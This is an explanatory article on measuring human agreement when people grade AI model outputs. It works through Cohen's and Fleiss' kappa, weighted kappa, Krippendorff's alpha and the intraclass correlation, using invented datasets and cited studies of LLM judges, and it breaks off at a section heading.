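# Human agreement on graded model outputs: Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, agreement on failures, and the human ceiling

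## What is measured when several people grade the same model outputs?

Researchers and developers often judge an AI model by asking people to grade its outputs, such as news summaries, answers to medical questions or replies in a customer-service chat. Most of these outputs have no answer key, so a person has to read each one and decide whether it is good enough. Two people reading the same output often decide differently, and inter-rater agreement measures how often they decide alike. The statistics used to measure it are older than language models and come from fields such as content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories by hand.

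Now that language models do much of the grading, human agreement also matters for testing automatic judges. An automatic judge is a program, usually a language model, that grades outputs in place of a person. The usual test compares the judge's grades with human ones, so it is less reliable if the human grades are inconsistent.

### How a grading study works

A study starts with a sample of outputs and a rubric, the written instructions that define a good or a failed output. Each item to be graded is either one output or one output paired with one criterion. In the second case, a summary graded for accuracy and fluency counts as two items. Two or more raters grade the same items without conferring. The researchers then combine the raters' grades into one reference label per item, run the judge on the same items, and count how often its grades match the reference labels.

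*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from the 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences in which people graded longer machine-written texts. Among the papers that gave sample sizes, the median was 170 items and the range was 10 to 23,040. The most common number of raters was three (32%), followed by two (20%). None of the papers used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

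*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) sets out conditions that must hold for agreement between raters to be informative. The guidelines must be in writing, so that a new rater could learn them. Raters must work alone, since otherwise their agreement may come from discussion rather than the rubric. They should come from a well-defined population, since crowd workers and physicians bring different assumptions to a medical answer. The sample must resemble the full set of outputs, because a pilot on easy cases will overstate agreement on the hard ones.

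What counts as agreement depends on the form of the grade. With pass/fail grades, two raters either match or they don't. On an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 for coherence, raters can also be close without matching, but a plain count of matches treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. A strict rater who scores every output one point below a colleague would never match that colleague, although both rank the outputs the same way. Partly for this reason, *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) argues that researchers should report correlation alongside agreement.

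Failure categories describe what went wrong, such as an invented fact or an ignored instruction, and have no natural order. Two raters can agree that an output failed but disagree about why. That counts as agreement if the researcher first reduces the categories to pass or fail, but not if the researcher compares the categories themselves.

Mei and colleagues found that 26% of papers used pass/fail or similar two-way grades, 22% used scales with points labelled in words, 21% used purely numeric scales and 13% used categories. In 22% of papers, raters picked the better of two outputs.

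### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same grade. For pass/fail grades, a table with four cells holds all the information needed: *a* for items both raters failed, *b* and *c* for items only one of them failed, and *d* for items both passed. Dataset A is an invented example with 200 outputs.

| Dataset A | Rater 2: fail | Rater 2: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
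| Rater 1: fail | *a* = 30 | *b* = 10 | 40 |
| Rater 1: pass | *c* = 10 | *d* = 150 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Raw agreement = (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 180 / 200 = 90%.

Each rater failed 40 outputs (20%), so neither was stricter overall, but they agreed on only 30 of those failures. Most of their 180 matches (150) are outputs that both passed. Raters would match on some outputs even if they graded without reading them, so many studies also report a coefficient such as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

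With three or more raters, some items will have raters who match and others who don't. Artstein describes the usual solution, which is to count pairs of raters. If *m* raters grade an item and *f* of them fail it, the share of agreeing pairs is

[*f*(*f* − 1) + (*m* − *f*)(*m* − *f* − 1)] / [*m*(*m* − 1)],

and raw agreement is the average of this share over all items. Dataset B, also invented, has 100 outputs and three raters, who form three pairs on each item.

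| Dataset B: fail grades on the item | Items | Agreeing pairs | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 3 of 3 | pass |
| 1 | 10 | 1 of 3 | pass |
| 2 | 8 | 1 of 3 | fail |
| 3 | 12 | 3 of 3 | fail |

The 82 unanimous items contribute 246 agreeing pairs and the 18 split items contribute 18, so raw agreement is 264 / 300 = 88%. Of the 300 individual grades, 62 (about 21%) are fails.

Counting only unanimous items would give 82% for the same grades, so readers need to know which count a paper uses. The gap can be much larger than six points. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a study by Haber and colleagues, in which three raters labeled each of 15,000 online comments as an attack or not. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, while counting by pairs gives about 66% agreement.

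### Reference labels

The reference label is the grade that researchers treat as correct for an item. They often use the majority vote for pass/fail grades and the average for scales. Some instead adjudicate, either by having the raters discuss the items they disagreed on or by having another person decide. In about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined, the researchers explained how they settled disagreements. Of these papers, 38% used a majority vote, 24% an average and 17% a consensus process.

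The same outputs and grades can give different failure rates, depending on the rule for combining the grades. In Dataset A, the two raters split on 20 items, so those items have no majority. The model has 50 failures (25%) if one fail grade is enough to fail an output, and 30 (15%) if both raters must fail it. Dataset B has 20 failures by majority vote, 30 if one fail grade is enough, and 12 if all three raters must fail the output.

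### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence about reliability, which is easily confused with validity. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) defines reliability as the consistency of an instrument and validity as its correctness relative to a desired standard. It gives the example of two thermometers, a mercury one consistent to within 0.1 °C and an infrared one consistent to within 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but it could still read two degrees too high every time. Similarly, a human grade is reliable if another rater would give the same grade, and valid if it is right.

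Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for validity. If raters contradict each other, some of them are wrong or the grading scheme does not suit the data. Agreement does not guarantee validity, however, because two raters can share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

Dataset A illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose each output has one correct grade, and 25 of the 150 outputs that both raters passed should have failed because they cite a source that does not exist, which neither rater checked. Raw agreement is still 90%, and nothing in the table would reveal these errors. The raters have made two errors on each of those 25 outputs and one error between them on each of the 20 split items. Even if every other grade is right, that is 70 errors in 400 grades, an average accuracy of 82.5%.

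Disagreement puts an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. When one rater passes an item and the other fails it, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 20 split items contain 20 errors and average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. In general, the limit for two raters with pass/fail grades is (1 + raw agreement) / 2. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, however. If both raters were wrong on every item they agreed about, their average accuracy would be 5%, even with raw agreement at 90%. This is very unlikely in practice, but only outside evidence can rule it out.

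James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Graders told to fail every answer longer than 200 words would agree almost perfectly, but their grades would give the developer very little information about quality. James recommends that researchers publish evidence of validity alongside the agreement figure, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an external reference.

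A rater may disagree with their own earlier grades as well as with other raters. Amidei and colleagues, following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, call consistency within one rater stability and consistency across raters reproducibility. Agreement between raters measures reproducibility, but unstable raters will lower it. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that existing benchmarks contain no repeat grades from the same human raters, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in them comes from settled differences of opinion and how much from raters who would have graded differently on another day.

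### What researchers use an agreement figure for

Researchers use agreement to test the rubric, to estimate how noisy the reference label is, and to set a bar for an automatic judge.

Testing the rubric is the oldest of these uses. Artstein describes a loop in which researchers write guidelines, have several people apply them to a sample, study the disagreements, revise the guidelines and try again. Full-scale grading starts once agreement is high enough, and it may need only one rater per item. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) note in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that low agreement can mean the task is poorly defined or that the texts do not differ in any way raters can reliably notice, so a low figure alone does not identify the fault.

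In SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries scored from 1 to 5, Haldar and Hockenmaier report that agreement among experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. This rise is evidence in favor of the rubric if the experts still graded independently in the second round. If they had seen each other's scores, it may only show that they adjusted their own to be closer.

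Agreement indicates how noisy the reference labels are, meaning how easily they could have come out differently. In Dataset B, 18 of the 100 majority labels were decided by two votes to one, so a different grade from either grader in the majority would have reversed the label. A judge that graded every output correctly would still lose points wherever the majority was wrong, which is one reason people speak of a human ceiling on measured performance.

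When human agreement is the bar, a judge passes if it matches people about as well as people match each other. Checking this requires more than one human grade per item, which many datasets lack. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested language-model judges on three benchmarks. For SummaC, where the task is to label a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source, they had only one human label per summary to compare with the judge's. SummEval has scores from three experts and five crowd workers on every summary. In MT-Bench, where raters choose between two chatbot conversations or declare a tie, they could use only the 761 of about 2,400 examples that had at least two human ratings.

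Whether a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can depend on which human answers it is compared with. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people code how 41 papers described their human grading and labeling work, and settled disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Two people coding independently gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. The best language model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, but matched the individual coders' original answers only 74.8% of the time. On the team's chance-corrected measure, the model's agreement was marginally higher than the human figure in both comparisons.

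### How often studies report agreement

For a long time, most papers with human evaluations did not report how much the graders agreed. In a 2019 review of 135 such papers, published between 2008 and 2018 at conferences on natural language generation, Amidei and colleagues found an agreement figure in 24 (18%). Sixteen of the 24 dated from 2016 or later. Haldar and Hockenmaier cited the 18% figure in 2025, crediting it to Celikyilmaz and colleagues, who had taken it from the 2019 review. The figure describes practice before the current generation of language models.

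Newer counts are higher. Mei and colleagues found an agreement figure in 46% of their 284 papers, and in 51% of those that reported having more than one rater. They counted any reported figure, regardless of its quality. They add that measuring agreement may be unnecessary when raters settle every disagreement by discussion.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered the creation of datasets as well as the grading of model outputs, using a language model to extract the details of 2,667 tasks. They found no agreement measure for 58% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025 (1,103 of 1,901), compared with 66% for 2018 to 2021. Those shares include tasks with a single rater, where agreement can't be measured, so they somewhat overstate how often researchers failed to report agreement. They also found that researchers who evaluated model outputs were less likely than those who built datasets to report quality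 checks of any kind, including agreement.

Only 17% of the papers that Mei and colleagues counted stated how many items the agreement figure was based on, so readers usually cannot tell whether 90% agreement came from 20 outputs or 200.

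## How are Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa computed, and which one fits a study?

Raw agreement in Dataset A was 90%, but two raters who each pass four outputs in five will match on most of them by chance. Kappa coefficients subtract this chance agreement and rescale what is left:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance. Kappa is therefore 1 when raters always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often. Several coefficients share this formula and differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

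### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published his coefficient in 1960, for two raters who grade the same items. He estimated chance agreement from each rater's own totals. For Dataset A, the steps are:

1. Raw agreement is 180 / 200 = 0.90.
2. Both raters failed 20% of outputs, so by chance they would both fail 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of them.
3. Both passed 80%, so by chance they would both pass 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.
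4. Chance agreement is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68.
5. Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69.

In counts, the raters had 180 matches, and 136 would be expected by chance. That is 44 more than chance, out of a possible 64, or 0.69. Kappa can also be computed from disagreements. The raters had 20, and 64 would be expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 20/64, which is again 0.69. Coefficients for ordered scales build on this second form.

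With pass/fail grades, one can put the four cells of the table straight into the formula. After multiplying out and cancelling, what remains is

Cohen's kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)].

For Dataset A this is 2(4,500 − 100) / (40 × 160 + 40 × 160) = 8,800 / 12,800 = 0.69.

The method works for any number of unordered categories, such as failure types. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* has a table of 223 psychiatric patients who each received two diagnoses, one from ordinary clinical practice and one under strict research criteria. The options were schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and other. The two diagnoses matched for 131 patients (58.7%). Multiplying the two methods' shares for each diagnosis and adding the four products gives a chance agreement of 0.27, so Cohen's kappa is 0.43. Chance agreement is much lower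 than in Dataset A because four categories leave more ways to differ.

Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Chance agreement is the agreement expected of two imaginary raters who have the real raters' failure rates but grade without regard to the output or to each other. In Dataset A, it is 0.68. A table of grades doesn't record how the raters reached them, as AgreeStat points out, so the formula can't identify lucky guesses and remove them.

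The coefficient depends on how the imaginary raters are assumed to grade. If they flipped coins, chance agreement on pass/fail grades would be 0.50 and Dataset A would score 0.80. James lists this version as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, from 1954, and notes that researchers rarely use it.

### Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa is for exactly two raters. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss published a coefficient for any number of raters, as long as every item gets the same number of grades. The raters can differ from item to item, so it suits crowd work, where dozens of workers may each grade a handful of outputs.

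As before, raw agreement is the average share of agreeing pairs. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, derive it for any number of categories. If *m* raters grade an item and *x* of them choose a given category, one squares *x* for each category, adds the squares, and computes

share of agreeing pairs = (sum of squares − *m*) / [*m*(*m* − 1)].

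Suppose two raters attribute a failure to an invented fact and a third attributes it to an ignored instruction. One of the three rater pairs agrees, so the share of pairs that agree is (4 + 1 − 3) / 6 = 1/3. With only pass and fail as categories, this formula is the same as the pair formula given earlier for Dataset B.

Chance agreement comes from the pooled grades of all raters. In Dataset B, 62 of the 300 grades are fails, a share of 0.207. Two grades drawn at random from the pool would both be fails with probability 0.207² = 0.043 and both be passes with probability 0.793² = 0.629. Chance agreement is therefore 0.672. Raw agreement was 0.88, so

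Fleiss' kappa = (0.88 − 0.672) / (1 − 0.672) = 0.208 / 0.328 = 0.63.

### Why Fleiss' kappa is not Cohen's kappa for more raters

James describes Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's, and so do many textbooks. What it actually extends is Scott's pi, a coefficient for two raters that William Scott published in 1955. Scott pooled the two raters' grades before computing chance agreement, whereas Cohen kept them separate. With two raters per item, Fleiss' kappa and Scott's pi are the same number. (James does note this equivalence a few lines later.)

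The distinction makes no difference in Dataset A because both raters failed 20% of the outputs. Suppose instead Rater 1 is stricter, with *a* = 30, *b* = 20, *c* = 0 and *d* = 150. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but Rater 1 fails 25% of outputs and Rater 2 fails 15%.

- Cohen's chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.675, and Cohen's kappa is 0.225 / 0.325 = 0.692.
- Scott pools the grades into one failure rate of 20%. Chance agreement is 0.68, and Scott's pi is 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.688.

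With pass/fail grades, Scott's chance agreement exceeds Cohen's by half the squared difference between the two failure rates, here 0.10² / 2 = 0.005. Scott's pi is therefore never higher than Cohen's kappa. The two are nearly equal when the raters are similarly strict, but differ more when one rater is much stricter. For example, if Rater 1 fails 80 of 200 outputs and Rater 2 fails only 20 of those 80 and no others, raw agreement is 0.70, Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Scott's pi is 0.20.

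At the same raw agreement, Cohen's kappa is therefore higher for two raters with different failure rates than for two who are equally strict. This is awkward when a study aims to show that one rater could stand in for another, and it is the main argument for pooling the raters' failure rates. The argument against pooling is that if the same two people graded everything, their separate failure rates are known, so there is no reason to average them.

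### A fixed panel of three or more

When the same three or more people grade every item, Cohen's approach can be extended in two ways. Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa is the average of Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters. Conger's kappa, from 1980, is instead the result of averaging raw agreement and Cohen's chance agreement separately over all pairs, then putting the two averages into the kappa formula.

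Dataset B does not yet specify who gave which grade. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 each failed 17 outputs and Rater 3 failed 28, with these results for each pair:

| Pair | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.645 | 0.634 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.645 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.669 | 0.638 |

Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa is 0.638. Conger's kappa is (0.88 − 0.669) / (1 − 0.669) = 0.637, and Fleiss' kappa for the same grades is 0.634. Even with one rater much stricter than the others, the choice of statistic changes kappa only in the third decimal place.

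The average of the pairwise kappas is undefined if any two raters both passed every output, because their chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Conger's version is undefined only if this happens to every pair. The table of pairwise kappas is still useful to publish because it shows when a single rater disagrees with everyone else, which the overall figure does not.

### Ordered scales and weighted kappa

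The coefficients so far give no credit for near misses. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight, from 0 for a match to 1 for opposite ends of the scale:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

A linear weight is the distance between the two grades divided by the largest possible distance, and a quadratic weight is the square of the linear one. On a 0–2 scale, a one-point disagreement has a linear weight of 0.5 and a quadratic weight of 0.25, and a two-point disagreement has a weight of 1 under both.

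In the following invented example, two raters grade 100 outputs from 0 to 2.

| | Rater 2: 0 | Rater 2: 1 | Rater 2: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Rater 1: 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| Rater 1: 2 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 72 outputs, and ordinary Cohen's kappa is 0.55. They differ by one point on 24 outputs and by two points on 4. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.16. Given the raters' totals, chance alone would produce one-point disagreements on 42% of outputs and two-point disagreements on 20%, so the chance disagreement is 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.41. Linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.16/0.41 = 0.61. With quadratic weights, kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.305 = 0.67.

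Weighting does not always raise the figure. Keep the same totals and the same 72 matches, but let the raters differ by one point on 16 outputs and by two points on 12:

| Disagreements | Cohen's kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by one point, 4 by two | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 16 by one point, 12 by two | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Readers can't compare a weighted kappa of 0.67 with another study's figure unless they know the weights. Researchers should choose the weights before looking at the results, because they can compute all three numbers in a second. With pass/fail grades, the choice of weights doesn't matter because two different grades can only be one distance apart.

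### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha handles many of the cases above with a single formula, 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement). It works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale, and missing grades. Observed disagreement is the average distance between grades on the same item. Chance disagreement is the average distance between all pairs of grades in the study, regardless of item or rater, so alpha pools grades as Scott's pi does.

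For pass/fail grades or unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. With this distance and no missing grades, alpha is higher than Fleiss' kappa by (1 − Fleiss' kappa) divided by the total number of grades. In Dataset B the difference is 0.37 / 300, which raises the figure from 0.634 to 0.635. Even with two raters and complete data, alpha for unordered categories differs from Cohen's kappa because alpha pools the raters' grades, although James writes that the two are mathematically equivalent. For the unequal raters above, who failed 25% and 15% of 200 outputs, alpha is 0.6883, Scott's pi is 0.6875 and Cohen's kappa is 0.6923.

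For an ordered scale, the distance between two grades is the square of the number of ratings from one grade to the other, counting only half of the ratings at each end. The two raters in the 0–2 example gave 40 zeros, 60 ones and 100 twos in total. The distance is therefore (20 + 30)² = 2,500 from 0 to 1, (30 + 50)² = 6,400 from 1 to 2, and (20 + 60 + 50)² = 16,900 from 0 to 2. A disagreement between 1 and 2 counts more than one between 0 and 1, although both are one point apart. Ordinal alpha for that table is 0.69, a little above the quadratic-weighted kappa.

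When grades are missing, alpha uses the pairs that remain. An item with three grades provides three pairs, an item with two grades provides one, and an item with a single grade is excluded. Moons and Vandervieren warn that such formulas assume grades are missing at random. If raters skip the outputs they find hardest, the remaining grades will show more agreement than the full set would have, and no coefficient can correct for this bias.

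### How the choice changes the number: the JAMN Bot study

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people graded its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2, separately for groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer) and correctness. The groundedness grades cover only 39 answers because a filter blocked four hostile prompts before the chatbot could look anything up.

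| Same grades, different measures | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Items with unanimous grades | 89.7% | 55.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Mean pairwise kappa, linear weights | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.894 | 0.687 |

For groundedness, the three coefficients are within 0.05 of each other because the raters rarely differed. For correctness, they range from 0.52 to 0.69. The raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness, and Fleiss' kappa counts every such split as a full disagreement. One of the three raters was also a little stricter on correctness, with a mean grade of 1.14 against 1.28 and 1.30. Reporting only alpha would give readers quite a different impression of the same 129 grades than reporting only Fleiss' kappa.

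Farinas and colleagues were right to prefer an ordinal measure for a 0–2 scale. They averaged weighted kappa over pairs of raters, saying that it does not extend to more than two. That limit applies to Cohen's original formula, but not to weighting in general. One can average the observed and chance weighted disagreements over all pairs before computing kappa, as Conger's method does for exact matches. Ordinal alpha is also a weighted coefficient and works for any number of raters.

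The same three people later used the same rubric to grade a second set of answers to the same questions, from a full-precision version of the chatbot's model. The deployed version stores its numbers with less precision to save memory. Ordinal alpha for the second set was 0.661 for groundedness and 0.643 for correctness. The fall from 0.894 to 0.661 on groundedness is larger than any difference between coefficients in the table. An agreement figure describes particular raters grading particular outputs. With about 40 items, a few answers can also change it substantially.

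Farinas and colleagues also used weighted kappa to compare an automatic judge, GPT-5.4, with the median of the three human grades. On the original answers, linear-weighted kappa was 0.40 for groundedness, with 28 of 39 exact matches, and 0.14 for correctness, with 18 of 43. On the full-precision answers, kappa was 0.39 for groundedness and 0.46 for correctness, with 30 of 43 exact matches. They suggest that agreement on correctness improves as the answers get better, but two sets of answers from one small model are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the two setups also differed in hosting provider and document-fetching code.

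### Numeric scores and the intraclass correlation

For scores on a numeric scale, such as 0 to 100, exact matches are too rare to be informative. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from raters or random error.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out the version for a fixed panel. They model each score as an overall mean, plus an effect of the item, plus an effect of the rater (how generous that person is), plus leftover error. A standard analysis of variance gives three quantities, called mean squares: MS-items for variation between items, MS-raters for variation between raters, and MS-error for the rest. With *n* items and *k* raters,

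ICC for a single rater = (MS-items − MS-error) / [MS-items + (*k* − 1) MS-error + (*k*/*n*)(MS-raters − MS-error)]

ICC for the panel's mean = (MS-items − MS-error) / [MS-items + (1/*n*)(MS-raters − MS-error)].

Suppose one rater scores four outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a colleague scores them 3, 5, 7 and 9. MS-items is 13.3, MS-raters is 2 and MS-error is 0, so the single-rater ICC is 13.3 / (13.3 + 1) = 0.93. If the colleague instead scores three points below the first rater, giving 1, 3, 5 and 7, MS-raters rises to 18 and the ICC falls to 0.60. The ordinary correlation between the two raters is 1 in both cases, because correlation ignores any constant gap.

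James lists six variants of the ICC, with a single-rater and a panel-mean version of each of three models. The one-way model is for studies in which different people score each item. The two-way random model, which Li and colleagues used, treats the raters as a sample from a larger population and counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The two-way mixed model is for studies concerned only with these particular raters, and it measures consistency, so the toy raters would score a perfect 1. Readers need to know which variant a paper used to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.9".

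The choice between the ICC for a single rater and the ICC for a panel's mean score matters most, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. If one rater's ICC is 0.50, the mean of 12 such raters has an ICC of 0.92. The right figure to report depends on which scores the researchers will use. If one person will grade each output in the full study, the panel figure is irrelevant.

### Does the grading scale itself affect agreement?

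Li and colleagues used the ICC to test whether people and models agree more on some scales than on others. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student and model scored every item once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100), with fractions allowed. The students did the rounds in random order, about a week or more apart. The models are much less capable than those in use in late 2026, so the exact levels of agreement are dated.

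| Scale | ICC, human panel | ICC, model panel | ICC, human mean against model mean | Average gap between the means, as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement between people and models. The evidence against 0–10 is stronger than the evidence for choosing 0–5 over 0–100, where the difference is 0.013 on 150 items. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 was best for rating how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 was best for MT-Bench. When they reran two of the models at different levels of randomness, 0–5 usually came first.

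The weak result for the 0–10 scale may also be largely due to a few people. Li and colleagues computed the ICC separately for the six men and six women among the students. The men's ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's barely changed (0.933 and 0.932). With only six people in each group, one or two who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused this difference, so it is weak evidence about men and women in general.

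The differences between benchmarks are much larger than the differences between scales. These are the figures for 0–5:

| Benchmark (what raters score) | ICC, human panel | ICC, model panel | ICC, human mean against model mean | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| MoralChoice (responses to moral dilemmas) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 9.5% |
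| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 8.5% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 10.0% |

The two panels are not quite comparable, because Li and colleagues present these ICCs as the reliability of whole panels, and the human panel had twice as many members. If they are panel-mean figures, the ICC for a single rater is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), where *R* is the panel's ICC and *k* is the number of raters. For SummEval this gives about 0.53 for one student and 0.18 for one model. A panel of twelve models would then have an ICC of about 0.73, which is much closer to the students' 0.93 than 0.57 is, but still well below it. A panel's ICC can also be much higher than that of a single rater. On MT-Bench, the students' 0.90 corresponds to about 0.43 for one student.

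The average gap between the human and model means is about 10% of the scale on both SummEval and STS-B, but the ICC is 0.58 on SummEval and 0.91 on STS-B. The ICC compares disagreement with the spread of scores between items. STS-B's sentence pairs range from unrelated to nearly identical, so a gap of half a point on the 0–5 scale barely lowers the ICC. If most of SummEval's summaries get similar scores, the same half point can be as large as the difference between a better summary and a worse one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average gap alongside the ICC. Kappa similarly depends on how common each grade is.

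They also checked whether each model agreed with itself across scales, using all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks. After the scores were converted to a common range, the average ICC across the three scales was 0.96 for MoralChoice but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where the weakest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.48. A judge's scores on different scales are therefore not interchangeable, at least for open-ended answers.

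### Outputs with several labels

If raters can tick several failure categories for one output, such as invented facts and ignored instructions, none of the kappas above applies directly, because they all assume one grade per rater per item. Moons and Vandervieren review the alternatives, most of which begin by treating each label as a separate yes/no question.

With two raters, a common method is to compute Cohen's kappa for each label and average the results. Pooling instead averages raw agreement and chance agreement over the labels first, then applies the kappa formula once. The results can differ widely when a label is rare. Suppose each of two raters marks invented facts in exactly the outputs that rater failed in Dataset A, so Cohen's kappa for this label is 0.69. Each also marks 4 of the 200 outputs as offensive, with no overlap. Raw agreement on that label is 0.96, chance agreement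 is 0.961, and kappa is −0.02. The average of the two kappas is 0.33, while the pooled kappa is 0.61.

Moons and Vandervieren cite a 2008 simulation by De Vries and colleagues in which the pooled figure was almost always closer to the true value, especially when chance agreement was 0.6 or higher. Pooling also works when nobody used a particular label, for which Cohen's kappa is undefined. However, the pooled 0.61 in this example doesn't show that the raters never agreed on what was offensive. If that label matters, researchers need to report it separately.

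For more than two raters, Moons and Vandervieren propose their own coefficient. It pools the labels in the same way but computes chance agreement from all raters' grades together, as Fleiss did. They prove that it equals Fleiss' kappa when every rater picks exactly one label and all labels have equal weight. It also lets researchers give serious failures more weight, leave some grades missing, and include sub-labels that a rater can tick only after ticking the main one. But the coefficient assumes that two raters who both leave a label unticked agree just as much as two who both tick it, and they say users should decide whether that is appropriate for their data.

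A 1981 method by Mezzich and colleagues avoids this assumption. For each pair of raters, it divides the number of labels both ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked. If one rater ticks "invented fact", "ignored instruction" and "wrong tone" and the other ticks "invented fact" and "bad formatting", they share one of four labels, so their agreement is 0.25. Chance agreement is the average of the same ratio over all pairs of label sets in the study, regardless of item. The method cannot give labels different weights or handle sub-labels.

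### Choosing a coefficient

For pass/fail grades, choosing between Cohen's, Conger's and Fleiss' kappa rarely changes the value by more than 0.01 unless some raters are much stricter than others. The form of the grade affects the value more, as the correctness scores for JAMN Bot show. In the table, "fixed panel" means that the same people graded every item.

| Raters per item | Panel | Form of the grade | Missing grades | Coefficient |
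|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed | Pass/fail or unordered categories | No | Cohen's kappa |
| 3 or more | Fixed | Pass/fail or unordered categories | No | Conger's kappa or mean pairwise Cohen's kappa |
| 2 or more, same number each time | Changing | Pass/fail or unordered categories | No | Fleiss' kappa (Scott's pi if there are two) |
| 2 or more | Either | Pass/fail or unordered categories | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal |
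| 2 | Fixed | Ordered scale | No | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| 2 or more | Either | Ordered scale | Yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal |
| 2 or more | Fixed | Numeric score | No | Two-way ICC, for one rater or the panel mean |
| 2 or more | Changing | Numeric score | No | One-way ICC |
| 2 or more | Either | Several labels per output | Yes or no | Moons and Vandervieren's kappa, plus a figure for each label |

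## What does a kappa value mean, and why can it be low when raters mostly agree?

Cohen's kappa for Dataset A is 0.69 and Fleiss' kappa for Dataset B is 0.63. Researchers often interpret kappa using a scale from 1977, which labels both values "substantial" agreement. But kappa depends on both how often the raters match and how common failures are among the outputs, so two raters who match on 90% of outputs can have a kappa of 0.80 or 0.28.

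### The Landis and Koch bands

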